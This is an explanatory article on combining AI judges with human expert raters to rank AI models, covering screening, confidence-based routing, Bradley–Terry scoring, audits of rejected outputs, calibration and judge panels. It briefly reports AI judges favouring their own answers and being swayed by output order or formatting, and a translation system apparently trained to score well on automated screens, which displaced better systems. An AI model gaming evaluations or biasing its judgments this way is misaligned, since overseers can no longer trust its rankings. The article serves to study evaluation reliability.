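# Using AI judges and expert raters together to compare AI models

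## How a mixed human and AI evaluation works

A mixed human and AI evaluation ranks AI models through many pairwise comparisons of their outputs. An AI judge, a model prompted or trained to grade outputs, removes clear failures and decides the comparisons in which one output is plainly better. Human experts decide the rest. The aim is to produce the ranking the experts would have reached on their own, using far less of their time.

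Evaluators ask for preferences because much of what people want from AI models, such as a legal memo that would satisfy a lawyer, has no answer key that a program could check it against.

### Comparisons, win rates and scores

The basic unit of the evaluation is a comparison, in which a rater gets one prompt and two outputs and picks the better output or calls a tie. Evaluators try to hide everything else from the rater. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where people upload their own data and get back two finished analyses. The site shuffles which analysis appears on which side and hides the models' names until the person votes.

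A model's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins. On DSArena, Claude Opus 5 won 324 of 366 comparisons (88.5%), and GPT-5.6 Sol won 433 of 551 (78.6%). Win rates are easy to misread because they depend on a model's opponents. A middling model compared mostly with weak models can have a higher win rate than a strong model compared mostly with other strong models.

The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, allows for the opposition. It gives each AI model a score, and the difference between two scores predicts the odds of winning. If model A has score a and model B has score b, then

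P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. If raters prefer A to B in 75 of 100 comparisons, and B to C in 75 of 100, the odds are 3 to 1 in both cases. The natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.10, so scores of 1.10 for A, 0 for B and −1.10 for C fit both results. The gap between A and C is then 2.20, and the formula gives a probability of 0.90 that raters would prefer A to C, even though nobody has compared the two directly.

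Real verdicts never fit a set of scores exactly, so software searches for the scores that make the recorded verdicts most probable. Leaderboards usually scale the scores so that a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. On that scale, Claude Opus 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 133 points, which means odds of about 2.15 to 1, or about 68 wins in 100 comparisons.

### Whose verdict counts

A mixed evaluation estimates the overall result that human experts would have produced if they had judged every comparison in the set. The result has to be estimated because the method is meant to spare experts from judging most of the comparisons.

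Experts disagree, so a mixed evaluation needs to define what counts as the human expert judgment. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses the majority label when several people have rated the same comparison. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) uses the collective answers of several annotators in place of a gold label, because experts are expensive and often unavailable. On some material, the majority label reflects only weak agreement. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people chose between arguments, and pairs of raters agreed only 56.0% of the time. The AI judge matched the majority in 72.0% of cases.

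Human raters may not prefer the better output. In 37 of the DSArena comparisons, three AI judges agreed that one report had the better figures and the other was more correct. Human voters picked the more correct report 40.5% of the time, while the judges picked it between 67.6% and 78.4% of the time. A mixed evaluation that used those voters as its standard would count the judges' disagreements with them as errors. If the judges were right, the problem is the choice of raters, since DSArena's voters were users of the site and not vetted specialists. Changing which comparisons go to the voters and which go to the judges would not fix that.

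### Why neither kind of rater is enough

Expert comparisons take a long time. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals from 44 occupations compare pieces of work such as reports and spreadsheets, and one comparison took over an hour on average. Their design called for nine comparisons per model on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 in total. At an hour each, that is about a working year of expert time for a single model, though graders sometimes ranked several pieces in one sitting, so the total time may have been shorter. Experts are also hard to recruit, and *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) gives this as a reason why researchers so often use AI judges in place of physicians.

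AI judges cost far less than human raters. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, paid their raters, mostly graduate students, $20 for judging 20 questions. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, put the cost of an AI judge at $0.25 to $4.16 per thousand verdicts, depending on the judge. At these rates, a dollar pays for a human rater to judge one question, or for an AI judge to give about 240 to 4,000 verdicts.

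A mixed evaluation keeps human raters because an AI judge's errors are biased. Random errors mostly cancel out over enough comparisons, but bias remains however many verdicts the same judge gives. Sun and colleagues had three current AI judges repeat 500 human comparisons. Each matched the human vote only 66% to 67% of the time, and the disagreements had a pattern. People chose the report with more figures in 69.7% of cases, against an average of 56.7% for the judges, so such judges would repeatedly underrate a model that is good at making charts. The judges also favored analyses that had used more software tools, choosing them 67.9% of the time, against 60.6% for people.

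Some of the AI judges' biases are unrelated to taste. In the clinical study, GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers so strongly that its ratings correlated negatively with those of the specialists. *CodeHOI* (2026) reports that, in tests on computer-generated hand movements, reversing the order in which a judge saw two outputs changed between 11.7% and 20.0% of verdicts, depending on the judge. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) found that AI judges that rank models in roughly the right order can still exaggerate the differences between them.

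An agreement rate of 66% can be close to the rate at which experts agree with each other. In the GDPval study, the automated grader also agreed with experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time. Much of the grader's shortfall from 100% comes from comparisons on which raters don't reliably agree with each other.

### One comparison from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, the prompt is to build a quarterly budget spreadsheet from figures in an attached file, and models A and B have each produced one.

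The AI judge first screens each output separately for basic requirements, such as whether a spreadsheet exists and whether it uses the attached figures. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 frequently promised a deliverable and then failed to provide it. Screening rejects such outputs before an expert spends an hour on them. Some evaluators also screen whole models this way. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) recommends using an AI judge to eliminate the weakest candidates and saving intensive human evaluation for the stronger ones, whose differences are subtler.

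If both spreadsheets pass, the AI judge then reads them side by side and returns a verdict and a confidence, a number from 0 to 1 meant to estimate how likely humans are to agree. For example, the judge in JudgeArena scores each output out of 10 and converts the gap into a probability with a formula of the Bradley–Terry form, 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3 × gap)). Scores of 10 and 1 give 0.94, while scores of 10 and 9 give 0.57. The evaluator has to check against human labels whether 94 people in 100 would agree with a verdict given at 0.94 confidence.

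The next step is to route each comparison using a confidence threshold that the evaluator has set, say 0.85. Under the basic rule that Jung and colleagues use, the judge's verdict stands if its confidence reaches the threshold, and otherwise the judge abstains. Their system passed abstentions to a stronger AI judge, whereas a mixed evaluation passes them to people. With a confidence of 0.94, the judge's verdict on the spreadsheets is final; with 0.57, the case goes to the experts. A higher threshold should make the accepted verdicts match human ones more often, but it lowers coverage, the share of comparisons that the judge decides alone, and so raises the cost of expert ratings. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends a cruder rule that uses no confidence score. The judge runs every comparison in both orders, and if the verdict flips, the evaluator declares a tie or sends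 the case to a human.

The experts then rate the outputs that reach them without knowing which model produced each one. They should not see the AI judge's verdict either, because a rater who has seen it is no longer an independent check on it. In the 2023 study, Zheng and colleagues showed raters GPT-4's reasoning whenever it disagreed with their vote. The raters called the reasoning reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

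Having people rate the cases the AI rater is unsure about can improve accuracy, though the only example here shows a modest gain and comes from a related task, rating whether statements are factual. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people took over the 280 cases in which the AI rater's confidence was 0.62 or lower. They were right on 71.3% of those cases, compared with 60.5% for the AI rater. Accuracy over the whole set rose from 87.7% for the AI rater alone to 89.3% for the combination.

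Finally, the evaluator combines the human and AI verdicts into one estimate, usually with a correction, because simply pooling them would carry the AI judge's bias into the result. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model then converts the estimate into scores, which are used to rank the models being compared. This ranking may differ from the one that experts alone would have given.

### Clear failures and lopsided comparisons

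The AI judge settles two kinds of easy cases. Those settled at screening are clear failures, where an output misses a basic requirement regardless of what it is compared with. Those settled at routing are lopsided comparisons, where one output is much better than the other.

A clear failure and a lopsided comparison can each occur without the other. If both budgets ignore the attached figures, both are clear failures, and neither may be better than the other. If one budget is competent and the other superb, the comparison is lopsided but neither has failed. Some public voting sites let users record part of this distinction. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) draws on a set of 100,000 queries in which users could call a tie "good" if both outputs were equally good or "bad" if they were equally poor. Both kinds of tie count the same in a ranking, but the difference matters to someone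 deciding whether to use either model at all.

Screening also requires a judge with the right absolute standard, whereas comparison requires only that the judge put outputs in the right order. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared AI graders with human teaching assistants on 56 student projects, marked out of 100. Opus 5.5's marks averaged 41.2 points below the assistants' but had the highest correlation with them of any grader tested, 0.74. If the assistants gave two projects 90 and 70, a grader who was 41 points harsher would give them 49 and 29. The order would be the same, but with a pass mark of 50 both projects would fail. An AI judge can therefore be quite usable for choosing between outputs but very bad at deciding which ones pass, and an evaluator who has tested it on one job knows little about how well it does the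 other.

### The observation behind routing

Routing assumes that AI judges are most reliable when the difference in quality is large. This assumption goes back to a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, which introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. Six models answered the questions, ranging from GPT-4 to the much weaker LLaMA-13B. The researchers collected around 3,000 votes from 58 human raters and had GPT-4 judge the same pairs. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, compared with 81% agreement between two human raters.

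GPT-4 and the humans agreed about 70% of the time on pairs of models with similar win rates, and agreement rose to nearly 100% as the difference in win rates grew. The order of the answers also affected GPT-4's verdicts less when the difference was larger. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 67.5% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, which were closely matched, and in 98.8% of those between GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B.

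That is encouraging, but it isn't enough to support routing. Leaving out ties probably overstates the judge's agreement with humans on close pairs, where most ties would be expected. With ties counted, overall agreement between GPT-4 and the humans was 66%. The study also measures the gap between models averaged over many questions, whereas a router has to guess the gap in each comparison. Part of the rise in agreement is also simple arithmetic. If one model wins 95% of human votes against another, a judge that always picked that model without reading the answers would agree with the humans 95% of the time, but miss every case where they preferred the other model.

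Later studies point the same way with newer judges. In GDPval, agreement was highest for the less capable models, both between grader and expert and between one expert and another, because their work was easier to tell from a professional's. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, measured the gap between individual texts, which is nearer to what a router faces. They used 200 school reading passages that teachers had already compared for ease of understanding. GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict under a change of order for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and for 96% of the quarter furthest apart. (That is consistency, not agreement with the teachers, and a judge can be consistently wrong.)

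Brocai and Becker also raise a problem with routing, which leaves comparisons with a wide gap in quality between the models to the AI judge. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a close comparison is nearly a coin flip, so a wrong verdict there barely changes the scores, while a wrong verdict on a wide gap counts as strong evidence for the wrong model. They simulated judges that all agreed with humans 60% of the time and differed only in where their errors fell. The more the errors fell on wide gaps, the worse the ranking became. Routing therefore works only if the AI judge's mistakes on wide gaps are very rare, not just rarer than its mistakes elsewhere. When every model in the ranking is strong, most comparisons are close, so the experts decide most of them.

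## Screening out clear failures before human review

Experts never see the outputs or models that the AI judge screens out, so nobody notices when it rejects a good one.

### What a screen can check

Screening suits requirements that leave little room for judgment, such as whether a translation is in the right language, but an automatic check can get even these wrong. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports on a yearly contest between translation systems. The researchers ran a language-identification program over the translations and flagged any system that seemed to use the wrong language in more than 10% of cases. The program flagged 13 systems for Serbian in the Latin alphabet, mostly in error, because it often misidentified the text as a close relative such as Croatian or Bosnian. When the researchers converted the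 same translations to Cyrillic, which Serbian also uses, the program correctly identified them as Serbian. In Marathi, however, some outputs really were partly or mostly in Hindi. Screening with that program would have removed Serbian translations in the correct language along with the faulty Marathi ones.

Human raters need the requirements in writing too. Some systems in the contest wrote Serbian in the Latin alphabet when the task called for Cyrillic. Annotators seem to have marked every word in some of those passages as an error, but their scores for these passages ranged from 10 to 90 out of 100. The evaluator has to decide before rating starts whether using the wrong alphabet is a clear failure.

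Evaluators also have to decide how to count rejected outputs. In a comparison, the obvious rule is that a rejected output loses to any output that passes and ties with another rejected output. Leaving rejected outputs out of the count inflates the scores of models that fail often. *ICAT* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six video generators, including OpenAI's Sora 2, which refused 42% of requests. Sora 2 scored 0.43 out of 1 when the researchers retried the refused requests, reworded some of the prompts and scored only the videos they received. It scored 0.39 when they used only the first requests with the original wording and counted refusals as failures.

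### How wrong rejections change the scores

A screen can make two kinds of mistake, and they have very different costs. If it passes a bad output, an expert wastes some time and then marks the output down, so the model's score is still right. If it rejects a good output, the model's score falls and no expert is there to correct it. Assuming that experts catch every bad output that slips through,

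screened score = true score × pass-through

The true score is the share of a model's outputs that experts would accept, and the pass-through is the share of those acceptable outputs that pass the screen.

Suppose experts would accept 50% of model A's outputs and 43% of model B's. If the screen passes 80% of each model's acceptable outputs, the screened scores are 40% and 34.4%. A still ranks first, but the gap shrinks from 7 points to 5.6, which makes it harder to distinguish from chance. If the screen instead passes 75% of A's acceptable outputs and 90% of B's, the scores are 37.5% and 38.7%, and B wrongly ranks first. Having more experts rate the surviving outputs would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking.

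The order reverses when the ratio of B's pass-through to A's is larger than the ratio of A's true score to B's. In the example, these ratios are 90/75 = 1.20 and 50/43 = 1.16. If the true scores were 50% for A and 48% for B, pass-throughs of 80% and 84% would be enough to reverse the order. A judge's errors often differ between models, so screening is riskiest when the models are close, which is also when people most want to know which is better.

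Wrongly rejecting an output can do more harm when the evaluation uses comparisons, because the output then loses to every opponent that passes, including ones that experts would have placed far below it. Losses to much weaker outputs are the kind of error that did the most damage in Brocai and Becker's simulations.

A screen should be lenient because wrongly rejecting an output does more harm than wrongly passing one. A judge that passes every doubtful output saves less expert time but barely changes the scores.

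### A test on six video generators

Lai and colleagues measured how a real screen changes a set of scores. Their benchmark, ICAT, tests whether video generators show the accidents that dangerous actions can cause, such as hot oil splattering when someone drops frozen food into it. Each of its 909 cases has an opening image and an instruction. Three human raters check whether the video keeps the starting conditions and whether the risky action takes place, scoring each check 0 or 1. They then rate how well the outcome matches the documented accident, from 0 to 1. A video that fails either check gets zero for its outcome. Each video's final score is the average of its marks for the two checks and the outcome.

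After scoring everything by hand, the researchers replayed the process on 5,454 videos, one per case from each of the six systems. This time Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro made the two checks, and humans marked the outcome only if a video passed both. Human outcome judgments fell by 78.2%, from 16,362 to 3,567, but every system's score also dropped.

| System | Videos humans accepted on both checks | Videos the AI judge passed | All-human score | Score with screening | Drop |
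|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 515 | 309 | 0.500 | 0.388 | 0.112 |
| Sora 2 | 387 | 240 | 0.433 | 0.344 | 0.089 |
| Wan2.5 | 330 | 182 | 0.331 | 0.270 | 0.061 |
| SkyReels-V2 | 283 | 175 | 0.290 | 0.248 | 0.042 |
| WoW-1 | 242 | 143 | 0.252 | 0.219 | 0.033 |
| HunyuanVideo | 229 | 140 | 0.241 | 0.210 | 0.031 |

Humans had accepted 1,986 of these videos on both checks, and the judge passed 1,189. The screen therefore lost at least 40% of the videos that humans had accepted, and more if some of those it passed were ones that humans had rejected. (The scores fell by less than 40% because a rejected video can still earn a mark for one of the checks.)

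That loss is surprisingly large for a judge that agreed with the human raters 88.1% of the time on the starting conditions and 86.5% on the action. If the videos that humans accepted had passed the two checks at those rates, independently of each other, about 76% would have passed both. The judge's mistakes evidently leaned toward rejection, which can't be seen from an accuracy figure. An evaluator therefore needs to measure what share of human-accepted outputs the judge passes.

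The ranking of the six systems didn't change, probably because the screen affected them all similarly. For each system, the judge passed 55% to 62% as many videos as humans had accepted. The top system, Veo 3.1, had the largest drop in score because humans had accepted more of its videos and more of its score came from outcomes. Its drop of 0.112 was larger than its lead of about 0.07 over Sora 2, so it stayed ahead only because Sora 2 dropped by nearly as much, and the lead still shrank by about a third. Lai and colleagues conclude that the method can help sort videos for human scoring but can't reliably separate closely matched systems.

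A newer judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did much better. When it did the screening, no system's score changed by more than 0.037. When it also scored the outcomes, with no human input, the largest change was 0.035 and the systems' ranking still held. Human outcome marks therefore did not visibly improve the accuracy of the system scores. On individual videos, the new judge still agreed only moderately with humans about outcomes, with a kappa of 0.51 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The researchers kept the human marks as their reference.

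The experiment is a limited guide to mixed evaluations. It used graded scores, not preferences between two outputs, so it doesn't directly measure how many comparisons a screen would flip. Each system made eight videos per case, 43,632 in all, and the replay used only the one in each set of eight that human raters had scored highest. The 78.2% saving leaves out the work of choosing these videos. The choice may also have exaggerated the drops, since a set of videos that humans liked best gives a judge more chances to reject a good video than to pass a bad one.

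### Dropping whole models

Dropping a model before human review spares the experts all of its comparisons, which numbered 1,980 per model in GDPval's design. The reason to let AI judges do this is that they may be able to recognize the weakest models even when they can't rank the strongest.

*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* offers some evidence that an AI judge can screen out the weakest models. Five models wrote one-sentence interpretations of 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored all 3,560 sentences, and trained human raters scored 60 of them. Both ranked Command R+ and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the bottom two, so the study recommends eliminating the weakest models automatically. However, the AI judge ranked GPT-5.1, the human raters' favorite, only third, so eliminating three models instead of two would have removed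 it.

This is thin support because the human raters saw 12 sentences from each model, each about a different excerpt, and two random rankings of five models would share the same bottom two one time in ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro's sentences also often broke off in the middle. A much simpler check could have caught that, so the model's low ranking isn't good evidence that the judge can recognize a weak interpretation.

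The translation contest is a much larger test, and its results are discouraging. The organizers had 60 systems and could not afford to have people rate them all. They combined the scores of two AI judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, with those of three metrics that developers had trained to predict human ratings or quality judgments. For most language pairs, they sent about 18 systems on to human raters. For the rest, the automatic rank was the official result.

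Human ratings changed the order a great deal. A system called Shy-hunyuan-MT had come first on the automatic scores in all but one language pair, but human raters found Gemini 2.5 Pro the best overall, with a place in the top group in 14 of 16 pairs. Kocmi and colleagues suggest this happened because the developers of Shy-hunyuan-MT had trained it to score well with automatic raters closely related to those used to select systems for human evaluation. When developers can train against a screen, a model that has learned to score well on it may keep a better one out of the human evaluation.

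The worst mismatch between automatic scores and human ratings came in translation from English to Egyptian Arabic. Shy-hunyuan-MT was first on the automatic scores but got 3.2 out of 100 from human raters. Systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, an error that some automatic metrics can't detect. Human raters ranked Command A second among the systems, although it was 15th on the automatic scores. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) placed IRB-MT, a small model, only 22nd on the automatic scores, but human raters put it sixth of 18. They rated it only because the organizers reserved eight places for small, openly released models. No one rated the 19 systems that missed the cut, so there may have been others that human raters would have ranked much higher.

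The AI judges weren't the main cause of the problem in that case. GPT-4.1's scores alone ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 itself, Claude 4 and Command A as the top four, and all four were among the human raters' top five. But GPT-4.1 also gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 75 out of 100, so it too missed a failure that was obvious to Egyptian Arabic speakers.

For the 2026 contest, WMT (2026) announced that it would no longer use automatic scores to drop weak systems, though it might still remove obviously broken ones. The rating tool it chose, *Pearmut* (2026), makes this practical by collecting more ratings for higher-ranked systems. People first rate every system on a few items, and the tool then picks systems with a probability proportional to one over their current rank. With 15 systems and one pick at a time, the top system would get about 30% of the picks and the last about 2%. In simulations on past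 translation contests, *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) found that a rule of this type made fewer mistakes among the top systems than equal shares did. A good system that ranks low at first through bad luck can still move up because it keeps getting some ratings.

### Checking the rejected outputs

To account for wrong rejections, the evaluator also sends the experts a random sample of each model's rejected outputs, drawn at the same audit rate for every model, say 10%. The evaluator mixes these with the outputs that passed so that the experts can't tell which are which. The share of good outputs in the sample estimates the share among everything the screen rejected.

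Suppose models A and B from the earlier example each produce 1,000 outputs, and the screen passes 75% of A's good outputs, 90% of B's, and no bad ones. It rejects 625 of A's outputs, of which 125 are good, and 613 of B's, of which 43 are good. A 10% audit covers about 62 of A's rejected outputs and 61 of B's, and on average finds 12 or 13 good ones from A and 4 from B. Multiplying those counts by ten estimates how many good outputs the screen rejected. Adding these estimates to the good outputs that passed gives corrected scores that average 50% and 43%.

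The result of any single audit will differ somewhat from that average. If experts audit 10% of the rejected outputs, the corrected gap between A and B has a standard error of about 3.5 points, half the gap itself. Auditing 40% reduces the standard error to about 1.5 points, but the experts have to rate about 495 rejected outputs instead of 124. With the 762 outputs that passed, that makes 1,257 ratings, compared with 2,000 without screening. If the gap between the models were much smaller, the audit might have to be so large that screening would save almost no ratings.

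Auditing only the rejections that look doubtful finds more mistakes per hour of expert time, but it gives a misleading picture of the rest. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) shows that an uncorrected estimate from such selective audits can stay wrong however much data the evaluator collects. Evaluators can still audit doubtful cases more heavily if every rejected output has a known chance of selection and they weight the results accordingly. The study's method concentrates human audits where the AI judge is least reliable and corrects for this. On a task of sorting customer support tickets, it picked the best model in all 40 trials and cut the cost of auditing by 90%.

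Random audits also protect against a bad judge. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested its method with judges that scored everything too high, judges that shared most of their errors, and judges whose scoring was reversed on about 8% of cases. People audited 5% to 15% of the items. The estimates remained valid throughout because their validity depends on the random audits, not on the judges' accuracy. A better judge makes the estimates more precise, so the evaluator needs fewer human labels.

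An audit can find no mistakes even when the screening has rejected some good outputs. If experts check 60 rejected outputs from one model and none is good, as many as about 5% of its rejected outputs could still be good, or 30 out of 600. Evaluators who drop whole models can run the same kind of check by sending experts some outputs from a few randomly chosen dropped models.

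## Measuring how sure the AI judge is

After screening removes the clear failures, routing requires a confidence score for each remaining comparison. An evaluator can get this score from a single run of the judge, several runs, several judges, or a separate model that predicts when the judge is right. All of these methods give high confidence to some wrong verdicts.

### Calibration error and AUROC

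Calibration error measures how far the judge's confidence is from the rate at which humans agree with it. The evaluator groups verdicts by confidence and, for each group, finds the gap between the average confidence and the share of verdicts that match the human label. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, usually weighted by group size.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the judge's confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

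Suppose a judge gives five verdicts at 0.9 confidence and five at 0.6, and humans agree with four of the first five and two of the second. The gaps between confidence and the rate of human agreement are 0.1 and 0.2, so the calibration error is their average, 0.15. There are 24 ways to pair one of the six right verdicts with one of the four wrong ones. The right verdict has the higher confidence in 12 pairs and the same confidence in 10. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or 0.71.

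If the same judge had reported 0.99 and 0.95 instead, its calibration error would be 0.37, but its AUROC would still be 0.71 because the scores would rank the verdicts in the same order. If it had reported 0.6 every time, its calibration error would be zero and its AUROC 0.5, so its scores would be useless for routing. AUROC therefore matters more for routing. Human labels can show what agreement rate a score of 0.95 corresponds to, but no threshold can separate right and wrong verdicts that have the same score.

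### Confidence from a single run

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). When the judge is about to give its verdict, the evaluator can read the probabilities of "A" and "B", rescale them to add up to one, and use the larger as the judge's confidence. The judge doesn't have to generate anything beyond the verdict, but the model's provider has to reveal the probabilities.

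The judge's token probabilities are often too extreme. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested them on 490 pairs. In the pairs where they gave output A an average 3% chance of winning, A won 31% of the time. Asking the judge to write down a probability instead reduced the calibration error from 0.27 to 0.12.

Stated confidence of this kind adds only a few words of output. In 2024, Jung and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.550 on AlpacaEval, a set of human preferences between AI answers. Newer judges can do far better. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra state a probability with each verdict, and its AUROC was 0.894 on RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, and 0.907 on JudgeBench, which tests objective correctness. Not all of that improvement comes from better models,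 since it is easier to be sure that a sum is wrong than to be sure which of two decent answers people will prefer.

Stated confidence still fails on some tasks. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), judges compared passages by relevance to a search query, and their average confidence was almost the same for right and wrong verdicts. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model can be well calibrated on token probabilities and badly calibrated on stated confidence, or the reverse. A threshold that suits one measure may therefore be quite wrong for the other.

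Li and colleagues mainly studied JEV, a commercial judge that returns a verdict and label probabilities but no text. It cost $0.044 per thousand judgments, compared with $12.18 for GPT-6 Astra. Across 4,850 items, JEV was right 55.1% of the time when its confidence was below 0.6 and 97.8% when it was 1. Its AUROC was 0.88 on RewardBench and 0.73 on JudgeBench.

JEV's confidence was less useful when the worse answer was more elaborately written. Its AUROC on those pairs was 0.76, compared with 0.84 when both answers had the same style. On general responses with no reference text to check against, its average confidence was 0.91 but its AUROC was 0.498, so no confidence threshold would have helped.

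### Running the judge again

Another approach is to run the judge several times, with some randomness in its output, and use the share of runs that picked the winner as the confidence. If eight of ten runs choose A, the confidence is 0.8. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) found that calibration error was lowest for most models at about ten runs, which cost ten times as much as one, and that more runs tended to make judges overconfident.

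Vote share measures how consistent a judge is, but a consistent judge can still be wrong. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges rate 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between answers from two anonymous models. They then repeated the judging twice on 500 of these comparisons. One judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, reached the same result all three times on all 500, so its vote share would always have been 1. Yet it agreed only weakly with users across the 4,000 comparisons, with a kappa of 0.30.

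There is also little evidence that vote share works better than the signals that take less compute. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared vote share with stated confidence and a token-probability measure on 50 difficult science questions. Vote share had the highest correlation with correctness, at 0.31, but stated confidence was more useful for choosing which answers to keep. Either result could be due to chance with so few questions. The study concludes that none of the three is reliable on its own.

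Swapping the order of the outputs takes only one extra run, and a flipped verdict suggests that the comparison is close for that judge. The extra run is more useful for some judges than for others. JEV reversed its verdict on 46% of pairs where its confidence was below 0.6, but on only 3 of the 1,293 pairs where it was 0.9 or higher, so the swap added little information beyond the confidence. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, 52% of the flips came at a confidence of 0.9 or higher, and averaging its probabilities over both orders raised its AUROC from 0.817 to 0.905.

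Swapping the order of the two responses would have caught few of GPT-6 Astra's errors on JudgeBench. The model changed its verdict on only about 3 of the 350 pairs but got 24 wrong.

### Panels of judges

An evaluator can also ask several different models and treat a split vote as a sign of doubt. The idea is that models from different developers should make different mistakes, so a unanimous panel should almost never be wrong. Each extra judge requires another run.

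In practice, the judges make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel is worth with a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Averaging k independent votes divides the variance of the random error by k. If the judges' errors are correlated, the judges share part of the error, and averaging can't remove that part. The panel is worth k independent votes when r = 0 and only one when r = 1.

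Kohli ran nine models from seven developers on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each labelled by 100 people. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or 2.18, independent votes. Adding judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. The panel was unanimous on 319 questions and right on 90.9% of them, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when unanimous. A test on pairwise preferences gave a similar result of 2.0 independent votes.

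Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that even a panel of 32 judges was worth only about two votes by this measure. When they replaced one or two of the most accurate judges in small panels with less accurate ones that made different mistakes, the panels' accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

The overlap is especially bad for routing because it includes confident errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one judge made 84 confident errors, and the combined verdict of three other judges, all language models, gave the same wrong answer on 73 of them, so a second opinion would have caught few.

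Some figures overstate the overlap in judges' errors. Han and Kim found that three cheap judges from different developers all disagreed with the user's vote on 15.8% of comparisons, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. But each comparison had only one user's vote, and every competent judge would disagree with an odd vote. When Han and Kim combined many votes to decide which of two models was better, the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion in 23. Kohli's result is stronger evidence of shared error because each of his labels came from 100 people.

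Combining panel disagreement with other signals helps a little. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) builds a risk score from the panel's overall uncertainty, how poorly each judge's probability fits the rest of the panel, and how much the probabilities move when the order of the outputs or the grading instructions change. The score needs no human labels. On Chatbot Arena comparisons, its AUROC was 0.696, compared with 0.625 for the split in the vote and 0.674 for uncertainty in the panel's average probability.

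That is a small gain for a method that used 34 verdicts per comparison, from 17 judges that each saw the outputs in both orders. Even in the half of comparisons with the safest scores, the panel disagreed with the human label 19.5% of the time. However, the score can help identify some unanimous mistakes. In one case, all the judges chose the wrong answer, but their probabilities changed unusually much when the outputs were swapped.

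A panel can cost almost nothing to run if its members are ordinary computer programs. In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 short programs that score answers on features such as whether they stay on topic. Fewer than 20 were enough to reach an average accuracy of 78.1% across five sets of preferences. When the programs' verdict was uncertain, they used a small language model, OLMo-2-7B, instead. The combination was 5 points more accurate than OLMo-2-7B alone and 2.9 times as fast.

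The programs score each answer separately, so swapping the order can't change their verdict. But when the researchers added rich formatting to one of two equally good answers, the verdict changed 23% of the time. Because the programs score features of the text, they also seem unlikely to detect that a well-organized legal memo gets the law wrong.

### Simulated annotators

Jung and colleagues tried to make one judge imitate several people. Their method, simulated annotators, uses five example ratings from each of five people. The evaluator runs the judge five times on the same comparison, each time with a different person's ratings in the prompt, and averages the probabilities. The method selects the output with the higher average and uses that average as the confidence. If one person's examples lead the judge to favor A and another's lead it to favor B, the confidence ends up near 0.5. The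 method requires the 25 example ratings and, for each comparison, five runs with longer prompts.

These are the 2024 results for GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval:

| Confidence measure | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen label | 0.217 | 0.642 |
| Stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.550 |
| Five prompts, random ratings | 0.113 | 0.705 |
| Five prompts, majority ratings | 0.106 | 0.718 |
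| Simulated annotators | 0.095 | 0.723 |

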